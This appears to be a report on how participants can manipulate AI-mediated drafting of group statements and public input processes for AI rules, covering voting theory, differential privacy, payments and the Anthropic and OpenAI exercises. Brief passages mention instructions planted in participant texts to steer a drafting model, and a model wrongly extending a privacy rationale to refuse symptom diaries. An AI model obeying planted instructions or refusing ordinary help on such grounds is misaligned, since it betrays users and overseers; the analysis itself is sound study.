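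Random choice makes more sense when there are many decisions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random choice in models that choose between two responses to each of many queries. Drawing a new person for every query gives everyone the same expected value as drawing one person to decide them all. They prove that developers can build this lottery into a single model, exactly or as closely as they like, because the model's random choices can replace the draw. Over thousands of queries, each person's views prevail about as often as their chance of being drawn would suggest, but a group that needs only one statement doesn't get this averaging.

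Other lotteries leave more room for compromise. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes MaxParC, in which participants rate each option from 0 to 100. A participant who rates an option 30 approves of it if fewer than 30% of participants don't. A program works out who approves of what and draws one participant at random. From the options that participant approves of, it selects the one with the most approvals overall.

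In the earlier example, five participants each value their own favourite statement at 1, a shared compromise at 0.8 and everything else at 0. Choosing one participant's favourite at random gives each an expected value of 0.2. Under MaxParC, the compromise is certain to win if all five give it any rating above zero.

MaxParC is still manipulable. One of the five could pretend to find the compromise unacceptable and rate it 0. If the other four rated it 20 or lower, their approval lapses and everyone's average falls back to 0.2. If they rated it 50, their approval stands, and the defector gets their favourite one time in five and the compromise otherwise, for an average of 0.84. The defector gains only 0.04, and only if the others rated the compromise high enough.

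Heitzig and Simmons compared MaxParC with other voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, satisfaction averaged 61% under MaxParC, 57% under a random ballot and about 67% under several common majority methods. Strategic voters had no clear advantage over voters who put in little effort. They consider MaxParC best suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions, where good and bad luck can even out. Heitzig and Simmons tested it on fixed options rather than on drafts that respond to what people write.

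### A final vote between two drafts

The Habermas Machine already ends by having participants compare the initial and revised winners. Nobody has a reason to lie at that point, but participants can misreport earlier to influence which two drafts they will compare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a principle from 1990 work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A procedure is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to giving each participant their favourite item from a menu that depends only on what the others report. In a majority vote between two fixed drafts, the others' votes alone determine whether the result is already settled or left to you. By contrast, participants' opinions and critiques in the Habermas Machine help determine what is on their own menu.

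The final comparison can block a revision that most participants like less than the initial winner, but it doesn't protect against sabotage. A participant who is happy with the initial winner could write a confused or misleading critique to try to spoil the revised drafts. If this worked, everyone else would sincerely vote to keep the initial winner, without knowing that an honest critique might have led to a statement they liked better.

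Organisers could have one group of people write the opinions and critiques and another group vote on the two drafts. The voters would then have no reason to misreport, because they did not contribute to the drafts. The writers would still have a reason to misreport, and they would have no vote even though they are best placed to judge whether a draft reflects their views.

### Rankings in place of scores

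Replacing scores with rankings prevents participants from gaining influence by claiming to care more than they do. This matters most in systems designed to protect whoever is unhappiest. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the Habermas Machine's predecessor was tested with formulas ranging from one that counted every participant's score equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied participant's. Under the latter, anyone who could appear more upset than everyone else would have had complete control over the choice of draft.

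Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a system that ignores how strongly people feel. It treats each query a model will face as a separate vote in which people indicate only which response they prefer. This is strategyproof as long as more votes for a response never make it less likely and each person's total value is the sum of their values for the separate responses. Voting for the response one likes less can then only do harm. For the same reason, ordinary training on pooled comparisons is also strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of queries. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise instead estimate how strongly each rater feels, then either add up the estimates or favour whichever rater would be worst off.

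Ranking several drafts of a single statement is a different task, and participants can still gain by moving a rival draft to the bottom, as the five-person example showed. Ranking also does not discourage participants from exaggerating in their opinions or critiques.

Ignoring intensity can also harm people who have a great deal at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following one person at random, which also ignores intensity, can lose almost all of the achievable value when a few people care deeply about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then estimated the loss from people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and found that it was a limited fraction of the best achievable value in all four datasets. The data on model responses, which covered 2,387 people, are the closest to a test on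 text, but these people compared finished texts and made their choices before anyone applied the new rules to them.

A designer could instead set a minimum value that every participant must receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the system identifies those people from their own reports, participants have a reason to pretend they would fall below it, just as they may have a reason to pretend to disagree in the critique round.

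### Making each participant matter less

In a large group, organisers can weaken the incentive to lie by limiting how much any one person can change the result. McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, also does this. It adds carefully chosen randomness to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person's data.

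*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) defines differential privacy in a form suited to questions about incentives. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one participant's report never multiplies anyone's expected value from the outcome by more than e^ε. If values run from 0 to 1, a participant can therefore gain at most e^ε − 1 by misreporting, or about 0.105 when ε = 0.1.

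Unlike most strategyproof procedures, a differentially private one also limits what coalitions can gain. For ten people acting together at the same privacy level, ε becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the limit is e − 1, or about 1.72. That exceeds the whole scale, so it is uninformative. But the definition also prevents a change from dividing the expected value by more than e^ε, which gives tighter limits of 0.095 for one person and 0.63 for ten. The procedure therefore gives some protection against the coalition, though not much.

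The exponential mechanism is a common way to achieve differential privacy. Suppose it chooses among four drafts, and each draft's score s is the number of participants who rank it first. It selects each draft with probability proportional to e^(εs/2), so popular drafts are more likely to win but never certain to. The table shows what happens at ε = 0.1 when everyone ranks the same draft first.

| Participants | Chance that their unanimous favourite wins |
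|---|---|
| 5 | 30% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |

With a differentially private voting rule, a group of five would do only slightly better than choosing a draft at random. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee that covers any voting rule. With four drafts and ε = 0.1, a private version of the rule picks the right winner at least 95% of the time if about 93 voters would have to change their ballots to alter the result. In a two-way race among 200 people, that means winning by roughly 193 votes to 7. Among 10,000 people, 5,093 votes to 4,907 would be enough. They also prove that every differentially private method needs some margin of this kind.

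Another weakness of differential privacy as a remedy for lying is that people lose almost nothing by lying when their own report hardly matters. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that some people may then lie to protect their privacy. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) restores the incentive to be honest with a procedure that usually runs the exponential mechanism but occasionally switches to another, designed only to leave liars worse off. The combination is fully strategyproof if what each participant wants doesn't depend on what the others know. When the procedure switches, though, the group has to accept a result that nobody chose for its merits.

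The limits also weaken when a process has several stages. Pai and Roth explain that the privacy levels of successive stages add up. In the Habermas Machine, each person contributes five times: an opinion, a ranking, a critique, another ranking and a final choice. If every stage had a privacy level of 0.1, the total would be 0.5, and the tighter limit on one person's gain would rise from 0.095 to 0.39.

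Nobody seems to have built a differentially private system for drafting group statements, but researchers have built systems that write private summaries. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes one that uses a fixed list of concepts. A trusted operator converts each text into weights on these concepts, and the weights for one text can't add up to more than 1. The operator can also cap the total for a user who has written several texts. The operator sums everyone's weights, adds noise and gives the leading concepts to a language model, which writes the summary without seeing the original texts. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants.

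Razeghi used the caps to protect privacy, but they would also make some of the tactics in this report less effective. A furious paragraph could not count for more than the cap, and an instruction planted in it would never reach the model that writes the summary. The main drawback for a drafting system is that someone must choose the concepts before reading what people have written, so the list may omit a compromise nobody anticipated. *Urania* (2025), an earlier system for summarising chatbot conversations, partly avoids this problem by grouping similar conversations and describing each group with keywords. Both systems report common themes, but neither looks for wording that people on different sides would accept.

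### Paying for honesty

Economists often use money to make lying unprofitable. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, participants state how much each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and anyone whose report changed the result pays what the change cost the others. Suppose two people each value draft B at £10 more than draft A, and a third values A at £15 more than B. The third could get A by claiming it was worth £30 more, but would then pay £20 for a gain of £15.

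Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, show that similar payments can make the exponential mechanism fully strategyproof while keeping it differentially private. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such payments when several parties with different aims train one model. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. In a citizens' assembly, payments could also let people with more money buy more influence.

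Organisers could instead pay participants for answers that appear honest. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, does this without anyone knowing the right answer. Suppose people who enjoyed a restaurant think there is a 0.7 probability that another diner enjoyed it, while people who didn't enjoy it put the probability at 0.4. The organiser uses each person's review to predict another person's review and pays 1 minus the square of the prediction's error. A diner who enjoyed the meal expects to earn 0.79 by saying so and 0.70 by lying, provided that the other diner is honest.

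The scheme's weakness is that everyone could agree to say "good" regardless of the food. Every prediction would then be 0.7 and every outcome would be "good", so each person would earn 0.91, more than they would earn by being honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) calls dishonest equilibria like this a major problem.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to written reviews. A language model estimates how likely one reviewer's text is, given another reviewer's text about the same item. The more a review helps with this prediction, the more its author earns. To avoid rewarding similar phrasing, a model first summarises the reviews in a standard style. A second version rewards only what a review adds to a synopsis of the item, such as a paper's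 abstract.

The researchers tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. The second version penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily than the first. These results show that the method can reward informative writing, but they are weaker evidence that it rewards honesty, because the reviewers weren't trying to manipulate anything.

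Peer prediction is harder to apply when people disagree about values. Two reviewers of one paper have read the same text, so what one noticed is evidence about what the other noticed. No fact settles whether 16-year-olds should vote, but one person's opinion can still be evidence about another's, because someone who opposes the change may reasonably infer that opposition is more common than they had thought. If good polls have already shown how opinion divides, though, a participant's own view tells them almost nothing more about a randomly chosen stranger's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that peer prediction then fails, because giving the same answer regardless of one's view does at least as well as honesty.

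*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) identifies another gap in models of peer prediction, which assume that people care only about the payment and not about how anyone uses their answers. Participants in a drafting system misreport because they care about the result. A payment would therefore have to outweigh what they hope to gain from a statement they prefer, and a few pounds probably wouldn't be enough for a committed activist.

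Organisers who work with the same people repeatedly could reward honesty with influence rather than money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a scheme in which honest raters gain more long-term influence or payment than those who misreport. A standing committee using a similar scheme would need some way to detect honesty. Rewarding agreement with other members, which is easy to measure, would punish sincere dissenters, whose objections a mediator most needs to hear.

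### Publicity or privacy

The political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that open deliberation encourages sincerity. When people argue face to face, others can ask them to defend what they say, and someone caught contradicting themselves loses credibility. The Habermas Machine lacks this form of accountability because only the machine reads a participant's opinion or critique.

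Privacy also removes social pressure. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that participants may be more willing to share their true feelings when they don't have to address one another and can give their views anonymously. They say this sacrifices some of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that face-to-face discussion can build. In *Position*, a conference paper on AI and deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite research on how people use peer pressure to punish unorthodox views. Hiding an unpopular opinion from neighbours is also misreporting, so making opinions public may replace one kind of insincerity with another.

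Making opinions public also helps strategic participants, who generally gain more when they know what others think. In Myerson's bargaining example, the best honest plan worked only because the buyer and seller reported separately. Publishing opinions before the rankings would give participants some of the information that the networks trained by Holliday and colleagues used to manipulate elections.

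One compromise is to publish the opinions and critiques only after the final vote, under pseudonyms that participants keep from one session to the next. Nobody could then use the texts to plan a vote in that session. If the organisers also published the rankings, other participants could notice when someone had called a clause intolerable but ranked a draft containing it first. Enríquez and colleagues describe existing platforms, including Pol.is and deliberation.io, that verify people's identities while letting them take part under pseudonyms. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes people more honest with a drafting system. Publication would do little in a one-off assembly, where participants have no later session to worry about. It could also make a sincere change of mind look like a lie.

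### Finding agreement instead of writing it

Enríquez and colleagues would avoid having AI write group statements. They favour systems that find agreement among positions people have written themselves. On Pol.is, for example, people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Their argument is mainly about human agency. They think people learn from working out an agreement themselves and have less reason to feel bound by one that a machine produced.

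The proposal would also remove several opportunities for manipulation. Without a generator, an exaggerated opinion can't shift a whole pool of drafts, and there is no drafting model to follow a planted instruction. Everyone can see what each participant proposed. But participants still decide which statements to submit and can vote insincerely. The simulated attacks on Community Notes, which also selects from texts that people have written, show how a coordinated group could fake agreement between opposing sides.

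Giving up the generator could also make the statements worse. A good compromise often combines points that no single participant put together. Groups in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues modestly preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. Fish and colleagues found a larger advantage over statements written by members of small groups, although a model rather than the members rated them. A group might keep some of this benefit by using a model to identify where the members' statements overlap and asking the members to write the compromise themselves. That would take more of their time, and whoever wrote the draft could slant it in new ways, but the others could question that person directly.

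## What manipulability means for setting AI values

AI developers train their models to follow documents describing how the models should behave. A drafting system could produce all or part of such a document from the opinions of the people the models affect. The developer could then tell users who dislike a rule that people like them had agreed to it. Whether that is a good answer depends on what a group statement can prove when participants can misreport their opinions.

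### The argument

The case against relying on a group statement for this purpose has four premises:

1. The statement has authority (it gives people who disagree with it a reason to accept it) because it is evidence of what the people affected could agree to.
2. It is good evidence only if the opinions, critiques and rankings behind it track what participants really think.
3. The procedures that produce such statements are manipulable, so some participants can sometimes gain by misreporting.
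4. The reward for misreporting grows when one text governs a system that very many people use.

If all four are true, a group statement can't carry this authority on its own. Something else has to show that the reports were honest, or that the result is acceptable even if they weren't. Drafting systems could still supply one kind of evidence among several.

Losers usually accept election results, even though elections are manipulable too. An election gets most of its authority from an earlier settlement about who decides and from the chance to vote again, so nobody has to believe that the whole country could agree on the winner. A drafting process could have this kind of authority if, for example, a legislature had given it the power to decide. But a company that runs one on its own initiative has to rely much more on what the statement shows about people's views.

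Another possible source of authority is the fairness of the process. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that principles for AI should come from a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. It offers its own method as one way to do this, since every participant has an equal ability to express views and vote. But equal votes don't ensure equal influence when a procedure is manipulable, because a person who understands the scoring rule can affect the result more than someone with the same opinions who doesn't.

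### Can a result survive dishonest reports?

A statement can be acceptable even if some participants misreported their views. When everyone exaggerates, the exaggerations may nearly cancel out, and generative social choice guarantees honest groups a minimum level of representation whatever others submit.

A vote on the finished text helps more. Suppose a fresh sample of people compares the new rules with the current ones, and 80% prefer the new ones. They have no reason to lie in a two-way vote, so this is good evidence that most people would rather have the new rules, however strategically participants acted during drafting. It doesn't show that the draft is the best compromise available, and the draft could still contain a clause that few people would have chosen separately.

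Rules for an AI model raise a further problem because the reasons in the text also matter. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. A model trained on a group statement would therefore apply the statement's reasons to new cases.

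A participant who owns a pharmacy might want AI models to give less advice about medicines for business reasons, but claim to be worried about privacy. If the final text limits such advice "to protect users' privacy", everyone may be able to accept the limit itself as a compromise. But the model might then apply the privacy reason elsewhere and, though nobody wanted this, refuse to help people keep a diary of their symptoms. An insincere argument has no further effect after a referendum, but in a document that guides a model's judgement, it could keep influencing decisions for as long as developers use the document.

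### Manipulable does not mean manipulated

There are no known cases of strategic misreporting in a public exercise on AI values, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if a group statement had real power. Participants have had little to gain so far, and a successful misreport looks like an honest opinion. The lack of known cases is still somewhat reassuring, particularly because many people in laboratory studies and real elections don't vote strategically even when it would help them.

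Higher stakes don't increase everyone's incentive to manipulate the result equally. Suppose that changing one rule is worth a penny a year to each of 100 million users, or £1 million a year in total. No user would spend five minutes writing a tactical paragraph for a penny. But a company that could capture a tenth of the total, perhaps because the rule affects which products a model recommends, would gain £100,000 a year and could afford to hire people to influence the result. An organised campaign like the fake comments on net neutrality is therefore the better precedent for a high-stakes process, and the people running such a process should probably worry more about who can take part than about the details of the voting rule.

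Training can also magnify a small distortion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, in which developers use people's comparisons of responses to give each response y a score r(y), then train the model towards high scores. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

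where π₀(y) is the probability before this training and β is its strength. Take two responses that start out equally likely and deserve equal scores. If misreports raise one score by 0.1, the model will give that response 52% of the time when β is 1, but 73% of the time when β is 10. Developers who train on a written constitution use a variant of the same method, so a small change to how a model scores responses under the constitution could have a similarly large effect.

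### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to train a model on rules that members of the public had chosen. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* justifies the project by arguing that the public should have a say in how models behave because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

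A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Pol.is, where they could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

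The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus", the product over the opinion groups g of the estimated probability that a member agrees:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s).

If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.665. To match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. This put the cut-off at about 0.723, so the example statement would miss it, even though 82.5% of participants would agree with it if the groups were the same size.

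Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public one and Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. People who compared the models in conversation found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

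Because only 95 ideas could get in, a participant might have made room for a favourite by voting against a rival idea they agreed with. Choosing "pass" would have lowered the rival's score as much as "disagree" and would hardly have counted as a lie. On average, each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes. If about 70 came from each opinion group, and 90% of both groups agreed, the score would be 0.81. Seven people in one group could have pushed it below the cut-off by withholding their agreement. Because the software inferred the groups from the votes, a coordinated faction could also have posed as members of both, as in the simulated attacks on Community Notes.

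But a successful misreport would have added or removed only one idea out of 95, and replacing about half of the ideas hardly affected most test results. These tests didn't measure how well the models followed particular principles, though, so one rule might still have mattered a great deal on the subject it covered. Participants also had some reason to think their votes counted, because the invitation asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

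Several features of the exercise made it hard to manipulate. Recruiting through a survey company made it difficult for a faction to get its members in. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on nonsense. The researchers merged similar statements, so submitting the same idea many times brought no advantage. Each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements, so someone who wanted to block a particular statement might never have seen it. However, these features could not show whether a vote was sincere.

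Huang and colleagues had far more influence than any participant. They removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements, rewrote others and chose the scoring rule and cut-off. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. They discuss these choices openly. They had two or three people split and merge statements independently, and they published the data so that others could check their work.

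### OpenAI's exercises

OpenAI has tried several forms of public input. Its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a June 2023 pilot in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the US public which AI risks concerned them most. The results were supposed to inform how developers test models and decide when to release them. Someone who wanted tougher tests for one risk could have gained by understating their concern about the others.

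OpenAI also gave grants to outside teams to try out democratic methods. It reports that one team let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. This rewards tactical voting, because tokens are wasted on a statement that is sure to succeed. A participant does better to spend them on a close contest, even one they care about less.

The largest exercise concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. The researchers prepared four responses to each prompt, and participants ranked them and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned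 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

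A lone participant had little to gain here, because they could not see which passage of the Spec a ranking might affect and staff could reject any resulting proposal. A faction that gave the same false answers might have created a pattern for the model to find, but its members would first have had to get into the sample. Models also read participants' written explanations, so a participant could have planted instructions in them, as in the experiments on drafting systems.

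The organisers again held most of the power, because they chose the prompts, wrote the options and decided what to do with the results. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not show participants the final proposals, and that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also warns that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy because those parts are hard to interpret. Asking participants to approve the final wording would have been the most useful check, since it would have caught both misreports that distorted the proposals and honest answers the model misread.

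This exercise and Collective Constitutional AI both show that a developer can turn public input into rules for a model. Neither used a drafting system, so they can't show how well one would handle strategic participants.

### Who writes the rules now

Company staff still write the main documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that dozens of employees have contributed text. A group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback comes through forms, published criticism and what the company calls "democratic inputs", and it has led to many changes.

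The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

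Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which it wrote itself and uses in training. The new document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the earlier one listed separate principles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The public constitution of 2023 was also a list of separate principles, so repeating the process that produced it would not yield a document like the current one. A system that drafts continuous prose from opinions and critiques might, so companies have more reason to consider such a system and to find out whether participants can manipulate it.

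Leaving the writing to staff doesn't avoid manipulation. A lobbyist who wants to change OpenAI's Model Spec needs to persuade a small group of approvers, which may be easier than recruiting thousands of false participants. An organised campaign can also fill in feedback forms. Staff have their own interests too, and one of the three goals in the Spec is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to employees voting on three or more versions of a rule as well as to participants ranking drafts.

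A company also can't avoid the problem by training on people's comparisons without a written document. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters disagree, fitting one score to all their answers amounts to a voting rule. Given unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to any response, this rule ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule would. Holliday and colleagues found Borda highly manipulable in elections with three or more candidates.

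These comparisons weaken the claim that public drafting is uniquely open to manipulation, but they don't make a group statement better evidence of what people could agree to. If every method is open to influence, the useful questions are how much money or effort each kind of influence takes and whether outsiders can detect it. Lobbying of staff may leave evidence of meetings and messages that an investigator could find, while an insincere opinion from a real participant leaves no such evidence.

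### Who counts, what they value and how to combine it

Misreporting is only one way to influence a process that bases an AI system's values on those of a society. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in a way the person acting prefers. This covers honest argument and education as well as fraud. Baum sorts these actions by which of three choices they affect: who counts as a member of society, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the answers.

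The exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI answered these questions very differently:

| Choice | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | US adults who had heard of generative AI | English readers living in 19 countries |
| How to find out what they value | Votes on one-sentence rules | Rankings of four prepared responses |
| How to combine the answers | A score that rewards agreement across opinion groups | Models and researchers look for patterns, then staff decide |

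Each choice lets designers steer the result, because they can compare several ethically defensible methods and pick the one most likely to produce what they want. Suppose 70% of participants belong to one opinion group and 30% to another, and a proposed rule is supported by 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller. Overall support is 75%, enough for a two-thirds majority, but group-aware consensus is only 0.36, far below the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI. A designer who disliked the rule could choose group-aware consensus and truthfully say that it protects minorities.

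The designers cannot settle such questions by asking society, because they would first have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Baum concludes that the standard for judging these choices must come from outside society's combined values. This supports the argument about authority without relying on its premise about manipulable procedures, because the statement would depend on decisions the participants didn't make even if they were all honest.

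Other people can influence the process after the designers have fixed the rules. They can discourage opponents from taking part, spread disinformation or persuade people with good arguments. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could copy one many times to outvote everyone else. In Baum's most extreme example, a country builds a powerful AI system designed to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country could then change which values the system follows by killing the first country's people. Baum doesn't predict this, but uses it to show that a system may reward terrible acts if it considers only the values people hold now.

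Baum expects people to put more effort into manipulating AI systems as the systems become more powerful, which supports the premise about stakes. In 2024 the few existing systems were mainly for research, so there was little need to protect them. Baum recommended watching for more important uses and preparing countermeasures. Alternatives such as training an AI system to maximise happiness don't remove the danger, because designers can manipulate those too. Baum also suggests a hybrid in which public values decide some questions and a separate ethical standard rules out the worst results.

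The most immediate risk for companies may be false legitimacy. Authoritarian governments use sham elections to make their rule look acceptable, and Baum warns that developers could use a biased public process in the same way. A company could do this without falsifying any votes, by asking the public only harmless questions and settling the important ones privately.

### When the rules keep changing

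Companies revise these documents often. OpenAI usually tries to describe the behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and it changes the Spec as it releases new products and learns from feedback. If each revision involved a drafting system, regular participants would learn which kinds of critique the generator responds to. A faction could also ask for one small change per revision, each building on the last and too minor for anyone to resist.

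Timing gives organisers another kind of influence. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next. If support for a rule varies between 68% and 76%, and the rule needs 72% to pass, organisers can determine the result by choosing the date. They could reduce this problem by collecting opinions on several dates that they announce in advance.

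AI advisers could make strategic participation much easier, especially if they could predict other people's votes. The data that Anthropic and OpenAI published after their exercises would help them make those predictions. But the same data lets outsiders check the organisers' work, so withholding it would make those checks harder. If only some participants had good advisers, the rest would lose out to them.

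Participants might also ask an AI model for advice about the rules that govern it. Its developer would have trained it on the current rules, so its advice could favour keeping them, even if nobody intended this. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing their users were unusually alike. If many people relied on similar models for advice, a group statement could show strong agreement that came mainly from the models.

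OpenAI's current Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, instructs the model to help users reflect without treating its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A company that published the winner of the Habermas Machine's simulated election without letting participants vote would be treating predictions as decisions.

Regular revision has advantages too. A distorted rule need not last, because people who dislike its effects can object next time. Developers can also compare what people asked for with what those people later do. For example, the Model Spec contains defaults that users can override. If most of the people who called for a default later switched it off, their demand was probably mistaken, insincere or meant for other people. To check this, a company would have to link participants' opinions to their use of its products, which many would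 reasonably refuse to allow.

### Advice or decision

The Habermas Machine's designers describe its group statements as non-binding proposals that participants can criticise, refine and finally approve or reject. Public input on AI values has also been advisory, because the company had to approve even the proposals that participants liked.

OpenAI had reasons to keep the final decision in its 2025 exercise. Participants had judged one prompt at a time, so their rankings could not account for risks that appear only at scale, such as a model that helps someone target political messages at millions of people. Staff weighed the results against safety policy and practical limits, and were less willing to change rules at the higher levels of the Spec.

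Making the statement advisory reduces the expected reward for manipulating it. If a faction would gain G from a change, has a probability q of getting it into the statement, and the company then adopts it with probability p, the effort is worth p × q × G on average. With G at £10 million and q at 5%, the attempt is worth £500,000 if the process is binding, but £50,000 if the company adopts only a tenth of what the statement recommends. That may still be enough to motivate a faction, since broadband companies paid for comments on net neutrality that the regulator was free to ignore.

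An advisory process also lets the company choose which results to use. If a consultation produces ten recommendations and the company had already planned five of them, it can adopt those five and announce that it followed half of the public's advice, although the consultation changed nothing. OpenAI notes that its reviewers considered participants' preferences alongside changes already under way. To show that public input had made a difference, a company would have to record its plans beforehand and publish its reasons for each recommendation it rejected.

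A binding process would prevent this kind of selective use, and it could have some of the authority of an election if the people affected accepted it in advance. But it would also let successful manipulation directly affect the outcome, and it would remove a stage at which someone might catch a mistake. The organisers would need to check identities, draw participants at random and have a separate group approve the final text.

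A company could treat group statements as binding for some rules and advisory for others. A statement could be binding on matters such as a model's default tone, where users can change the setting and a manipulated result would do little harm. Rules that no user can override affect everyone, including people who had no part in the process, and offer the greatest reward for manipulation. For those rules, a group statement should remain advisory unless strong independent evidence shows that the people affected accept the result.
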